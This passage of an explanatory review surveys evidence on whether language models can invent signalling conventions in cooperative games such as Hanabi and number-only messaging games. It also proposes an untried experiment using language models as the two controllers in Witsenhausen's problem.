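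They also trained a small model, using another model's ratings of individual moves as the reward. Its score rose by 7.5 points, and its success rate in a different group guessing game rose from 61% to 73%. Because the model was rewarded for individual moves, these results don't show whether language models would invent a code if they were rewarded only for the team's result. Developers may not need models to invent one, because they can put existing conventions in the prompt, as the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) does with those of human players.

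Some evidence of codes comes from outside Hanabi. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), language models played one-shot games in which some could send each other only numbers. When the outcome depended on anticipating the other player, their messages concentrated on a few numbers, which suggests a shared convention. Cooperation fell in some groups. Models may therefore attach meaning to arbitrary symbols, but the experiment did not test whether they would use them to help a team, because the players had conflicting interests and no private information to share.

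The evidence that agents can learn to signal therefore comes mainly from specialised agents that practised one game at great length, with partners that learned alongside them or whose behaviour they had a model of. The evidence for language models is much weaker.

### Witsenhausen's problem itself

No published experiment appears to have used language models as the controllers in Witsenhausen's problem. The numerical methods that found rules with steps, such as the annealing of Mehmetoglu and colleagues, adjusted both controllers' rules centrally, so they don't show whether two agents could work out a convention between themselves.

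The experiment would be easy to run, and its results could be compared with the standard case's values of 0.96 for the best linear pair and about 0.167 for the best known pair. The researchers would have to disguise the problem, because a language model's training data may include it and the model could reproduce the answer. They would also have to decide whether the agents may agree on their rules beforehand. If so, the experiment tests whether the agents can find a good pair by reasoning. If not, it tests whether they can escape the best-reply trap through repeated play.
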